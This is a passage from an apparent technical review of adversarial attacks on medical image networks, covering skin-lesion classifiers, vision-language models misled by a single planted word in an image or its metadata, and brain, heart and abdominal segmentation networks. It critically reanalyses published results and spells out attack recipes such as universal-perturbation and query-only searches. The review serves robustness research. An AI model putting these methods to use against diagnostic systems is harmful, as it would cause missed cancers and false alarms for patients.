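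In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a melanoma network that uses attention modules to give some parts of the image more weight than others. The network's trained weights were online, so anyone could have run a white-box attack on it. One PGD step at ε = 2/255 cut accuracy from 87.5% to 10.8%, and four steps at 4/255 cut it to 0%. The paper also reports that the label changed for 74.7% of images in the one-step attack and 85.5% in the four-step attack. Both figures fit a clean accuracy of 85.5% better than the reported 87.5%, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the result.

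*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, September 2026) mainly studies how classifiers come to rely on the skin around a lesion, but it also reports an FGSM attack on four versions of EfficientNet-B4. The versions differ only in their training data. Base-Skewed was trained on HAM10000 with its natural excess of non-melanoma lesions, and Base-Balanced on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. The training data for the two CAMEO versions also included copies of images with the skin around the lesion replaced by synthetic skin of various tones. The test set contained 342 dermatoscopic images from HAM10000, half of them melanomas.

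| Budget ε | Base-Skewed | Base-Balanced | CAMEO | CAMEO-Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.743 | 0.848 | 0.836 | 0.795 |
| 0.001 | 0.345 | 0.213 | 0.325 | 0.409 |
| 0.01 | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.193 | 0.272 |
| 0.03 | 0.213 | 0.105 | 0.219 | 0.289 |
| 0.05 | 0.447 | 0.377 | 0.415 | 0.386 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

These ε values apply to inputs that the program has normalised by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For networks pretrained on everyday photographs, most developers use a standard deviation of about 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. With this value, an ε of 0.01 is only about 0.6 of a step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and an ε of 0.001 is about a seventeenth of a step. Saving the altered image as an ordinary file would round away the smaller change, so the fall to 0.213 at ε = 0.001 matters only if the attacker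 can alter the numbers inside the program.

Base-Balanced had the highest clean accuracy but the lowest accuracy at ε = 0.01, where it classified 29 of the 342 images correctly. Each class has 171 images, so its 313 errors included at least 142 missed melanomas (83% of all the melanomas) and at least 142 false alarms.

Accuracy rises back to 0.5 at larger budgets because of a weakness in FGSM. An attacker with a budget of 0.10 can also use any change that fits within 0.01, so Base-Balanced's true robust accuracy at 0.10 can't be higher than 0.085. FGSM's single large step overshoots, and the network probably gives every image the same label, which scores exactly 0.500 on a balanced test set.

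Four versions of one design are not enough to establish Attia and Mukherjee's claim that clean accuracy and adversarial robustness are "orthogonal", but they do show that the most accurate version can be the easiest to attack. The varied backgrounds seem to have helped a little, since CAMEO labelled 66 images correctly at ε = 0.01 and Base-Balanced only 29. But CAMEO still got four out of five images wrong, and PGD would probably have lowered its score further.

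### Training a second network to make the changes

PGD runs a new optimization for each image. Allyn, Allou and colleagues (2020) instead trained a second network, a generator, to produce the changes (*Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems*). Training the generator this way requires the target classifier's gradients, so the attacker still needs the classifier's parameters at that stage. Once trained, the generator can alter any new image in a single pass.

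The researchers trained DenseNet-201 on 8,012 HAM10000 images and tested it on 2,003. They trained the generator to make this classifier label every image a mole, and it succeeded on every image from the other six classes. Plain accuracy fell only from 84% to 67%, because two thirds of the test images were moles and were still labeled correctly. The share of melanomas detected fell from 58% to 0%. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the results for each class, fell from 68% to 14% and is a much better measure of the damage.

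The article's text swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but its results for moles confirm that 58% is the share of melanomas found. A network that labels everything a mole finds 100% of the moles, and the article gives 100% as the recall.

Allyn and colleagues also tested Finlayson and colleagues' assumption that people could not see the changes. Two observers looked at 50 images and flagged 58.3% of the altered ones and 57.5% of the unaltered ones, which is no better than guessing. They agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. The article does not report the observers' training or the size of the changes. The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, and a dermatologist looking at a full-size image might do better. The attack required less than five hours of human work and one consumer graphics card.

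Xu and colleagues also tried a generator, this time accepting any wrong label. With limits of 7 and 11, apparently out of 255, accuracy on new images fell to 30.1% and 21.9%, so the generator did less damage than one PGD step at 2/255. At the larger limit the AUROC was 0.493, so the network's scores no longer carried any information about the diagnosis. With uninformative scores, accuracy can be as low as 22% only if the network assigns most images to the rarer class. Melanomas are usually the minority in ISIC data, so most of these errors were probably false alarms.

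### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation is cheaper still to use, because the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tested such patterns on seven network designs. They used the HAM10000 images, with 7,000 for training and 3,015 for testing, and built each pattern as follows:

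1. Start with a blank pattern, in which every value is zero.
2. Pick a training image at random, add the current pattern to it and compute a small FGSM step for the result.
3. Add that step to the pattern.
4. If the pattern now exceeds the size limit, shrink it back to the limit.
5. Repeat with other training images, for at most 15 rounds.

To push images towards a chosen diagnosis, the attacker reverses the direction of the FGSM step so that it lowers the loss for the chosen class.

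The researchers limited the pattern's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values, to a percentage of the average image's length. A 2% limit allows a typical change of about 3.3 steps out of 255 per colour value, and a 4% limit about 6.6, calculated from the lengths they list. As a control, they added random noise of the same length.

The first number in each table cell is the result for the universal pattern, and the second is for random noise. All values are percentages of the test images.

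| Network | Label changed (4% limit) | Labelled melanoma (2% limit) | Labelled mole (2% limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 92.2 / 14.1 | 94.4 / 12.2 | 93.3 / 65.6 |
| VGG16 | 87.6 / 4.9 | 40.4 / 8.3 | 89.6 / 71.7 |
| VGG19 | 89.2 / 5.2 | 64.6 / 8.7 | 91.6 / 72.1 |
| ResNet50 | 91.9 / 11.6 | 92.4 / 11.8 | 97.9 / 66.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 94.5 / 16.7 | 97.3 / 16.1 | 92.4 / 61.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8 / 12.0 | 90.5 / 13.4 | 92.1 / 65.2 |
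| DenseNet-169 | 93.8 / 11.7 | 92.9 / 12.2 | 92.9 / 65.8 |

Without an attack, the networks labeled about 10% of the test images melanoma and 65% mole. An attack designed to make InceptionV3 predict melanoma raised the share it labeled melanoma to 94.4%, compared with 12.2% with noise. InceptionV3 therefore mislabeled at least 2,500 of the 2,680 lesions that were not melanomas. VGG16 was the main exception, labeling 40.4% of the images melanoma.

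The results for moles also imply many missed cancers, although they look less dramatic because most of the images were already moles. ResNet50 labelled 97.9% of the images as moles, which leaves only about 63 with any other label. The test set had 335 melanomas, so the network must have labelled at least 272 of them (81%) as moles. For InceptionV3, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 40%, though the true share may be much higher.

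An untargeted fooling rate near 90% doesn't show whether a clinic should expect missed cancers or unnecessary biopsies, because it counts both kinds of error. Under attack, InceptionV3 classified most images as either dermatofibroma, which is benign, or the combined class of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, which covers precancerous lesions and very early cancer. VGG16 classified most images as benign keratosis.

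Finlayson and colleagues tested the adversarial patch, a visible kind of universal pattern. They trained a small picture to raise the average probability of the wrong label across many images, positions, rotations and sizes, then pasted it onto the test images. White-box accuracy fell to 0%. As a control, they pasted in the real image that the network had most confidently assigned to the target class. Accuracy was then 67.5%, but the AUROC was only 0.482, no better than chance. Much of the harm to dermoscopy classification therefore came from pasting anything lesion-like onto the picture. A doctor would notice a patch, so this attack is limited to systems that process images without anyone looking at them.

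### Attacks prepared on a different network

For their transfer attacks, Finlayson and colleagues independently trained another network of the same design. Subtle PGD noise crafted on this network left the target with 37.9% accuracy, while visible patches left it with 1.37%. The transferred noise was less effective on dermoscopy images than in their other two tasks, where it left accuracies of 0.01% on retinal photographs and 15.1% on chest X-rays.

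The 37.9% still overstates the dermoscopy network's ability. Its AUROC under the transferred attack was 0.071, so it ranked nearly all malignant lesions below the benign ones, and no threshold would have made it useful.

These attackers knew the target's design, but Hirano and colleagues also tested their patterns on networks with other designs. Untargeted patterns made on InceptionV3 changed about 45% of the skin-lesion labels on the other networks, far more than noise did. Patterns meant to produce a chosen diagnosis failed on other designs. The share of images labelled melanoma stayed at about 10%, as without an attack. An attacker who makes patterns on a network of a different design could therefore disrupt a classifier but would struggle to control its diagnosis.

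### Attacks that use only the network's outputs

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, built universal patterns using only confidence scores. They attacked three of the networks from the earlier white-box work. Their search starts with a blank pattern and a set of broad ripples of different widths and directions. In each round, the program picks a ripple at random and adds a little of it to the pattern. It then applies the new pattern to 1,000 images, sends them to the network, and keeps the change if the total confidence in the original labels has fallen. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the ripple.

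The search ran for up to 5,000 rounds. Each round tests one or two versions of the pattern on 1,000 images, so a full search takes between 5 and 10 million queries, while AutoAttack's query-only method uses 5,000 per image. Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries hardly matters because the attacker runs the search once and can then reuse the pattern on any image. That is reasonable for software the attacker can run privately, but the operator of an online service could notice or block millions of queries. A search with only 100 images, which takes at most a million queries, still produced a pattern that changed over half of the labels on new images for InceptionV3 and VGG16, and about 30% for ResNet50.

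With the full search and the 4% limit, the patterns changed 72–79% of labels, compared with 88–92% for white-box patterns of the same size on the same three networks. The results of targeted attacks differ sharply by direction. The "noise" columns show the random control.

| Network | Labelled melanoma | Noise | Labelled mole | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 60.9% | 10.4% | 63.8% | 64.8% |
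| ResNet50 | 81.2% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 66.6% |
| VGG16 | 79.0% | 7.7% | 80.0% | 72.4% |

The query-only attacker could cause false melanoma alarms on a large scale, but pushing images towards "mole" had no effect on InceptionV3. On the other two networks, it moved only a little over a quarter of the images that were not already classified as moles under noise alone. Koga and Takemoto suggest that this is a side effect of their search, which adds up the confidence in "mole" over all 1,000 images. Most of these are moles that already have high scores, so only a few changes raise the total. An attacker who searched with melanomas alone might avoid this problem, so the low figures are poor evidence that missed cancers are hard to cause.

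### Noise, single pixels and written words

Attacking with random noise requires no knowledge of the network. In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) tested three kinds: uniform noise, noise under a Gaussian mask, and noise that follows an outline drawn by SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. They attacked ResNet-50 and three sizes of EfficientNet, using dermoscopic images from ISIC 2018 and images from the whole-body scans of ISIC 2024. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by 23.75% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 50%.

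Random noise usually has to be much stronger than a gradient-based change to have the same effect. In experiments by Hirano and colleagues, random noise with a typical size of 6.6 steps out of 255 changed 5–17% of labels, while universal patterns of the same size changed 88–95%. Results from noise are therefore more relevant to poor image quality than to hidden attacks.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2023), changing a single pixel made a network relabel a melanoma as a mole. Across the whole skin dataset, however, it was easier to make a normal image be classified as diseased than the reverse, as Koga and Takemoto also found.

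Vision–language models, which accept both images and text, can be attacked without technical skill. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) reports a test of three such models on 52 dermoscopic lesions, half of them melanomas, with diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples. The models were right 58–62% of the time on clean images. The researchers then added one misleading word to the image, the file's metadata, or both. Accuracy fell to almost zero, so the models misclassified nearly all the melanomas and nearly all the other lesions. Their stated confidence did not drop and their descriptions of the lesions changed little, so a user would have had little warning.

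In the same test, one of the models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 22 of the 26 melanomas on the clean images, which is a reason to judge the attacks' effect against the errors models make without them.

### Direction of errors and skin tone

Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring AI Fairness in a Continuum Maintaining Nuances*, counted melanomas misclassified as moles separately from moles misclassified as melanomas. They trained a plain convolutional network and a ResNet50 on HAM10000 to tell the two apart, and tested them on 1,564 images. They used three attacks: FGSM, random noise across the whole image, and noise only in the area that most influenced the network. They chose the attack settings arbitrarily, so the results can't show which attack is strongest.

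| Attack | Plain network: false alarms | Plain network: missed melanomas | ResNet50: false alarms | ResNet50: missed melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 63.4% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 10.9% |
| FGSM | 32.2% | 10.8% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Noise on the influential area | 32.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Random noise made the plain network mistake moles for melanomas and made ResNet50 mistake melanomas for moles. A hospital can't assume that a classifier's errors on noisy images will be false alarms rather than missed melanomas, even if that is true of another classifier for the same task.

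Paxton and colleagues define the rates of missed melanomas and false alarms within each class, but in their results the two rates add up to the attack's overall success rate, so both must be shares of all the images that the network had labelled correctly. The missed-melanoma figures therefore understate the share of melanomas missed. If the test set had HAM10000's ratio of about six moles to each melanoma, FGSM made ResNet50 miss more than half of the melanomas it had previously found, while causing false alarms for only about a fifth of the moles.

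The Hull group mainly asked whether attacks succeed more often on some skin tones than others. They estimated tone with the individual typology angle (ITA), which software computes from the lightness and blue–yellow balance of the skin around the lesion. A higher angle means lighter skin. Of the 1,564 test images, 1,345 fell into the "very light" group, 8 into "dark" and 5 into "brown", so one attack's 80% success rate on brown skin represents four images out of five.

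It is also unclear whether attacks succeed more often on lighter or darker skin. When the researchers used each image's average ITA, FGSM succeeded more often against ResNet50 on lighter skin, with a correlation of 0.71. They also devised a measure that uses the full spread of tones in an image and gives its distance from the image with the lowest average ITA. With this measure, the correlation was −0.81, which they interpret as more success on darker skin. Nearly all the HAM10000 correlations change sign between the two measures but stay about the same size, so the new scale probably runs in the opposite direction from the one they describe. If so, the two measures agree, and the conclusion about darker skin is wrong.

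ITA may not measure skin tone reliably in these images. Attia and Mukherjee tried to sort their HAM10000 test images by ITA but gave up, because shadows, hair or the lesion's pigment had darkened many of the "dark" images. Paxton and colleagues removed the lesion before measuring, which corrects for its pigment but not for shadows or hair.

They repeated the attacks on Fitzpatrick17K, a collection of photographs from two dermatology atlases, with skin types labelled by experts. Its test set had 63 images of brown skin and 16 of dark skin. The attacks succeeded at similar rates across skin tones, with slightly higher rates for darker ones. FGSM changed 63.3% of ResNet50's correct answers, causing more missed malignancies (34.3%) than false alarms (28.9%).

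Without an attack, Base-Balanced had an accuracy of 84.8% on HAM10000 but 64.0% on Attia and Mukherjee's own set of 100 ISIC images of darker skin. They did not test attacks on that set. In a separate test, they kept 150 lesions fixed and replaced the surrounding skin with six synthetic tones. Base-Balanced changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the version trained on varied backgrounds. Some of those changes may come from the software's lesion outlines, which overlapped only partly with the ones drawn by experts.

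## Attack experiments on brain MRI networks

Researchers have attacked brain segmentation networks much less often than skin-lesion classifiers. The largest experiments on 3D scans either average the results from two brain tasks with those from eight others or include no brain scans. These experiments are still useful because networks for the brain, heart and bowel often share the same designs and training methods. But organs differ in size, shape and contrast, so a ranking of networks on heart scans may not hold for brain scans.

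### A map of labels as the target

A segmentation network makes a decision at every voxel, and an attacker has to combine all of them into a single loss. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, write the usual loss as a sum over all voxels:

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label yᵢ of voxel i. One altered scan has to raise as many of these terms as possible, and a change that pushes one voxel towards the wrong label may push its neighbour back towards the right one.

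The plain sum also wastes effort, because it keeps growing as voxels that are already wrong become more wrong. Dense Adversary Generation, the method used in the 2018 comparison, avoids this by ignoring voxels once they have a wrong label. Newer attacks such as CosPGD keep every voxel in the sum but give more weight to those the network still labels correctly.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but no single event marks success against a segmentation network. If an attack makes the network miss 300 of a tumour's 1,000 voxels, the Dice score is 0.82, whether the missing voxels are a thin layer around the edge or a separate growth that a surgeon needs to know about. Adding the 95% Hausdorff distance helps slightly. This is the distance within which 95% of the points on each outline have a neighbour on the other, so it rises when a network marks tissue far from the true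 structure. In one experiment on abdominal scans, PGD and CosPGD lowered a U-Net's Dice by almost the same amount (43.7 and 43.2 points, where a point is 0.01) but raised this distance by 80 and 67 respectively.

Graphics cards rarely have enough memory for a 3D network to process a whole scan. As Li and colleagues explain, most programs cut the scan into overlapping cubes, segment each cube and blend the results. If neighbouring cubes overlap by half in all three directions, a voxel well inside the scan lies in eight of them. An attack that causes an error in one cube may fail to change the final segmentation, because the predictions from the other seven cubes also affect the voxel's label.

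### Attacking one MRI sequence or all four

Cheng and Ji (2020) tested whether attacking a BraTS network requires altering all four of a patient's scans, or sequences. They applied universal perturbations to the 2019 BraTS data to attack an ensemble of U-Nets. Altering all four sequences reduced the ensemble's performance by up to 65%, whereas altering just one reduced it only slightly.

The result suggests that a network can partly make up for one corrupted sequence with the other three. But an attacker who alters all four sequences has four times as many values to change. At the same budget per voxel, the total change is twice as large in overall length (L2 norm), which may explain some of the extra damage. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same overall length. An attack computed separately for each patient would probably do more harm through one sequence than a universal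 pattern does.

The effect of an attack should also depend on which MRI sequence it alters. Radiologists identify the actively growing part of many tumours by its brightness on the T1-weighted scan taken after contrast injection. An attack on that scan alone could plausibly remove this part from the segmentation map but leave the outline of the whole tumour nearly intact, because the outline depends more on the other sequences.

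In 2021, *Stratification by Tumor Grade Groups in a Holistic Evaluation of Machine Learning* examined which errors an attack causes in tumour segmentation. The researchers trained one network on glioblastomas, the most aggressive gliomas, another on lower-grade gliomas and a third on both, then attacked all three with FGSM. The glioblastoma network's performance fell the most on every test set, possibly because glioblastomas look fairly alike and the network had seen little variety. When the attack changed the images only slightly, the network trained on both types generally did best, but the differences were not statistically significant.

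All three networks lost sensitivity (the share of tumour voxels that they found) rather than specificity (the share of healthy voxels that they left unmarked). Missed tumour is the more dangerous error, but specificity can hardly fall in this task. In a brain of 1 million voxels with a tumour of 50,000, missing the whole tumour lowers sensitivity to 0%, while marking an equally large area of healthy tissue lowers specificity only to 94.7%. The experiment therefore shows that the networks missed tumour, but is weak evidence that they didn't also mark healthy tissue. The attack budgets ran from 0 to 1, and if the intensities ran over the same range, a change of 1 can turn a black voxel white, so only the results at the lowest budgets are evidence about hidden attacks.

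### AutoAttack on ten segmentation tasks

Daza and colleagues carried out the most systematic test that includes brain scans. They used the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a collection of 2,633 scans for ten tasks, two of which concern the brain. One is to outline gliomas in four MRI sequences, and the other is to outline the hippocampus, a small structure involved in memory, in a single sequence. They trained a separate network for each task on 80% of the labelled scans and attacked it on the remaining 20%, with perturbation limits from 5/255 to 16/255.

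To adapt AutoAttack, the researchers had its four attacks compute their losses at every voxel. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the Dice score below half of the task's clean average. On the Decathlon's test server, their own network scored 0.56 for brain tumours and 0.89 for the hippocampus. If its clean scores on the scans used for the attacks were similar, an attack had to push Dice below 0.28 for a tumour but only below about 0.45 for a hippocampus. An attack that lowered a hippocampus map's score from 0.89 to 0.50 would therefore count as a failure, although the map would be useless for measuring whether the hippocampus had shrunk.

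The two PGD-based gradient attacks did the most damage. Square Attack also consistently found adversarial examples, but it took far more computation because it has to search through cubes of many sizes and positions. FAB may have failed because it treats the network as linear near the input, an approximation that could be inaccurate when millions of outputs interact.

APGD-CE's large advantage over ordinary PGD may be partly due to the five-step limit. APGD-CE starts with steps of twice the budget, so it can use the full budget at once. Ordinary PGD with steps of 1/255 could move a voxel by at most 5/255 in five steps, whatever the budget. Larger or more steps might have narrowed the gap. The published comparison averages all ten tasks, so it doesn't show how large the gap was on brain scans.

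The size of the changes is also hard to judge. Before segmentation, Daza and colleagues rescaled each scan's intensities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the budget of 8/255 applied to these rescaled values, each could change by only about 3% of a standard deviation, much less than 8/255 of the full range from black to white.

### The ROG network and its cost on clean scans

Daza and colleagues also built a network, ROG, as a robust baseline. It processes the scan at four resolutions in parallel. Its nodes form a triangular lattice and pass information to the resolutions above and below. ROG has 2.6 million parameters, a tenth as many as U-Net++, an extension of U-Net. The small size matters because adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, is very slow on 3D scans.

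The researchers reduced the computation further with "free" adversarial training. The usual method runs a full PGD attack on every training batch before updating the weights once. The free method uses the same batch several times in a row, five in this case. Each pass produces gradients for both the weights and the voxels, which update the network and the attack at the same time. The perturbation budget during training was 8/255.

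Free adversarial training made ROG more robust on most tasks without making it perform much worse on clean scans. The gains were greatest for large structures, such as the liver, and clearly bounded ones, such as the heart's left atrium. Neither brain task fits this description well, because gliomas have irregular, blurred borders and the hippocampus is small.

The loss of performance on unattacked images from choosing ROG varies by task. The comparison below is with nnU-Net, which configures itself for each dataset and won the original Decathlon.

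| Task | nnU-Net, clean Dice | ROG, clean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Hippocampus | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean of all ten tasks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

ROG matched nnU-Net on the hippocampus but scored five points lower on brain tumours. The largest gap was on lung tumours, where ROG scored 0.36 and nnU-Net scored 0.69. These differences don't measure how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because nnU-Net combines several models for each task and ROG uses one small network. Daza and colleagues also don't state whether the version of ROG they submitted to the server was adversarially trained.

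In the example shown, a liver scan altered at 8/255, ROG withstood the attack far better than nnU-Net. ROG's outlines stayed almost unchanged, while nnU-Net's broke into fragments and its map no longer showed the liver tumour. A hospital would have to weigh that protection against ROG's Dice score on ordinary tumour scans, which is five points lower.

### The loss function changes the ranking

In *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models*, Wang and Xu (2024) found that the loss an attacker uses to compute gradients can matter more than the choice of network. They trained three versions of U-Net and one U-Net++ to segment the stomach, small bowel and large bowel in abdominal MRI scans, using a combination of Dice loss (1 minus the Dice score) and focal loss. They then attacked the networks using FGSM with ε = 0.009, or about 2.3/255. The table's last three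 columns give the Dice score after an attack on each loss.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Cross-entropy | Focal | Focal + Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, VGG encoder | 18 million | 0.751 | 0.406 | 0.511 | 0.577 |
| U-Net, ResNeXt-101 encoder | 96 million | 0.784 | 0.387 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| U-Net, EfficientNet-B7 encoder | 67 million | 0.799 | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| U-Net++, EfficientNet-B7 encoder | 68 million | 0.802 | 0.375 | 0.433 | 0.471 |

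Goodfellow and colleagues defined FGSM with the training loss. In these experiments, that loss gave the weakest attack on all four networks, and cross-entropy gave the strongest. For the ResNeXt version, Dice after the attack was 0.620 with the training loss and 0.387 with cross-entropy.

The formula for focal loss suggests why. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each voxel by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so that training concentrates on voxels the network finds hard. A voxel with p = 0.1 contributes 9 times as much to the gradient as one with p = 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about 380 times as much under focal loss. The attack is therefore driven mostly by voxels that are already wrong, and has little effect on the confident, correct ones it has to change.

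Wang and Xu's conclusion that the two networks with EfficientNet encoders were the most vulnerable holds only for the weaker attacks. Under the cross-entropy attack, the U-Net with an EfficientNet encoder had the highest remaining Dice score of the four networks and lost the smallest share of its clean score (43%), while the U-Net++ with the same encoder lost the largest share (53%). A developer who tested only with the training loss would have ranked these networks wrongly.

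They also report a negligible correlation between the number of parameters and the success of the attack. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because they compared only four networks, which had different encoders and were each trained once without much tuning. All the scores also come from a one-step attack with a small perturbation budget, so a multi-step attack would probably lower them much further.

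### Six 3D networks, without any brain scans

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (Malik, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) compared more designs than any earlier study, but none of its data are brain scans. Two of the four datasets are abdominal CT, one combines CT with another type of scan to show head and neck cancers, and only the fourth is MRI, with 150 scans of the heart.

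The researchers tested six networks of three types. U-Net and SegResNet are convolutional. UNETR and Swin-UNETR use transformers, which compare patches of the scan with one another, so they can relate distant regions directly. The two UMamba networks combine convolutions with Mamba, a newer design that reads the patches in sequence and keeps a running summary. On large scans, this takes less computation than a transformer's comparisons.

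The white-box attacks used a perturbation limit of 8/255, and PGD ran for 20 steps. On the heart scans, PGD cut Dice by 61.5 points on average, while random noise cut it by about 1. The table shows each network's Dice score under attack, calculated by subtracting the reported losses from the clean scores. The last column is for a frequency-based attack, which has a different kind of limit.

| Network | Clean | Points lost to PGD | Left after PGD | Left after FGSM | Left after frequency attack |
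|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.855 | 64.1 | 0.214 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| SegResNet | 0.897 | 69.2 | 0.204 | 0.666 | 0.545 |
| UNETR | 0.764 | 54.1 | 0.223 | 0.332 | 0.494 |
| Swin-UNETR | 0.842 | 62.5 | 0.217 | 0.561 | 0.484 |
| UMamba-B | 0.882 | 63.3 | 0.250 | 0.726 | 0.534 |
| UMamba-E | 0.809 | 55.9 | 0.250 | 0.517 | 0.516 |

In their abstract, Malik and colleagues call transformers the most robust type of network and Mamba networks the most vulnerable. The second claim is inconsistent with their averages over all datasets and attacks. SegResNet, a convolutional network, lost the most, 47.0 points, and the two convolutional networks lost slightly more on average than the two Mamba networks (44.8 points against 43.1).

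On the heart scans, the ranking depends on the measure, as it did for the skin classifiers in 2018. UNETR lost the least under PGD, but it also had the lowest clean score. The two Mamba networks had the highest remaining Dice, but all the networks were within five points of each other, and a heart map with a Dice of 0.20 is no more useful to a doctor than one with 0.25. The differences are larger under FGSM, where UNETR, supposedly the most robust design, had the lowest remaining Dice by a wide margin.

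The transformers' advantage comes from the abdominal CT scans. On the smaller abdominal dataset, Swin-UNETR had a Dice of 0.55 after PGD and UNETR had 0.48, while no other network scored above 0.32. On the head and neck scans, all six networks scored between 0.33 and 0.35. These results give little reason to expect transformers to withstand PGD better than the other networks on brain MRI.

Even on abdominal CT, UNETR's advantage may partly reflect a weak attack. Replacing one FGSM step with 20 PGD steps lowered SegResNet's score by another 40 points but UNETR's by only 3. The frequency-based attack lowered UNETR's score by 46 points, almost twice as much as PGD did. One explanation is that UNETR's gradients give PGD poor directions, a sign of gradient masking. The attacks' perturbation limits aren't directly comparable, so a longer PGD run with several loss functions would be a better test.

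All the attacks in this comparison tried to lower the Dice score directly. In Wang and Xu's experiment, adding Dice loss to focal loss weakened the attack on every network, and cross-entropy worked better than either. An attack using cross-entropy might therefore have lowered the Dice scores of Malik and colleagues' networks even further. CosPGD's extra weight on correct voxels made almost no difference, as its average drop in Dice score was within one point of PGD's on every dataset.

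### Frequency-based attacks and transfer

VAFA, the frequency-based attack in this comparison, came from an earlier project involving four of the same researchers. It divides the scan into cubes of 32 voxels per side and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to express each cube as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then rounds the strength of each wave, much as JPEG compression does, using the network's gradients to choose the most harmful rounding. Finally, it converts the waves back into voxels. VAFA limits the size of the rounding step, to 30 in the main tests, instead of using ε to limit the change to each voxel.

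VAFA was less effective than PGD on the heart scans in the white-box test, causing an average loss of 33 points, but its adversarial examples transferred well to other networks. The table shows the results when Malik and colleagues made adversarial examples on U-Net and tested them on the other five networks.

| Attack made on U-Net | Mean loss on other networks, abdominal CT | Mean loss on other networks, heart MRI |
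|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |
| FGSM | 3.4 points | 3.7 points |
| VAFA | 43.4 points | 23.3 points |

On abdominal CT, PGD examples lowered other networks' Dice scores little more than random noise did, which lowered them by 0.7 points. VAFA examples lowered those networks' scores as much as a white-box PGD attack had lowered U-Net's. A hospital that keeps its network's parameters secret would be fairly safe from transferred PGD examples in this setting, but not from VAFA.

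The two attacks had different limits, however, so the comparison is not entirely fair to PGD. Malik and colleagues measured how visible the changes were with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how similar two images look. On most datasets, the VAFA scans looked closer to the originals than the PGD scans did. On the heart MRI scans, PGD's looked closer, and all the attacks altered the images more noticeably. VAFA's success on MRI may therefore be partly due to larger visible changes.

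VAFA's advantage also disappeared on the head and neck scans. Adversarial examples made on U-Net lowered other networks' scores by 8.4 points with VAFA and 12.7 with FGSM. A method that transfers well on one organ may not do so on another, and this comparison didn't test transfer on brain scans.

To find out which waves caused the damage, the researchers filtered the changes before adding them to the scan:

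x′ = x + IDCT(DCT(r) ⊙ M),

where r is the change made by the attack, IDCT turns waves back into voxels, and the mask M keeps only a chosen band of frequencies. The broadest waves were responsible for the loss. Even the widest low-frequency band in the test, 32 of 96 frequencies in each direction, contains less than 4% of all the waves. Low-frequency changes look like gradual shifts in brightness, whereas people usually picture adversarial changes as fine grain. In *On Frequency Domain Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation*, Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2025) have since introduced another frequency-based attack on 3D medical scans.

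PGD transferred weakly, whereas in the 2018 brain results, attacks made on separately trained networks lowered Dice by 19 to 41 points. The 2018 networks processed the brain differently, were trained on only about 21 scans, and in SegNet's case lost 25 points from noise alone. The attacks may also have made larger changes to the images. Without a repeat on brain scans with a stated limit on the size of these changes, it isn't possible to tell which result is closer to the drop in a current brain network.

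Malik and colleagues also tested the transferred examples on SAM-Med3D, a segmentation model trained on a large mixture of 3D medical scans. PGD examples hardly affected it, and VAFA examples harmed it less than they had harmed the six smaller networks. The researchers attribute this to the large training set. SAM-Med3D also has a different design from the networks used to make the examples, which by itself tends to weaken transfer.

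### Brain-tumour classifiers

Some brain MRI networks give each image a single label, such as the type of tumour. They are easier to attack and evaluate than segmentation networks, and much of the recent work on brain scans uses them.

In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained seven networks to distinguish gliomas, meningiomas and pituitary tumours. They left out images without a tumour, so none of the errors in their experiment was a missed tumour. The networks fall into three families: BrainNet, which extends ResNet-101; BrainNeXt, which splits each block into many parallel paths; and Dilation networks, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area.

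BrainNeXt-152 resisted transfer attacks best, with an accuracy above 87% under FGSM at ε = 0.03 (about 8/255). BrainNet and the Dilation networks, which have similar designs, were much more vulnerable to adversarial examples made on each other. With 20 steps of PGD at the same ε, examples from a Dilation network reduced BrainNet's accuracy to 58.4%. Examples made on BrainNeXt networks barely lowered the accuracy of either family, so an attacker who used BrainNeXt as the substitute model would have underestimated how vulnerable the others were.

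Shrinking the images from 512 to 160 pixels per side and training without random flips and rotations also made the networks more vulnerable, although their accuracy on clean images stayed high. The attacker had only a tenth as many values to alter in the smaller images.

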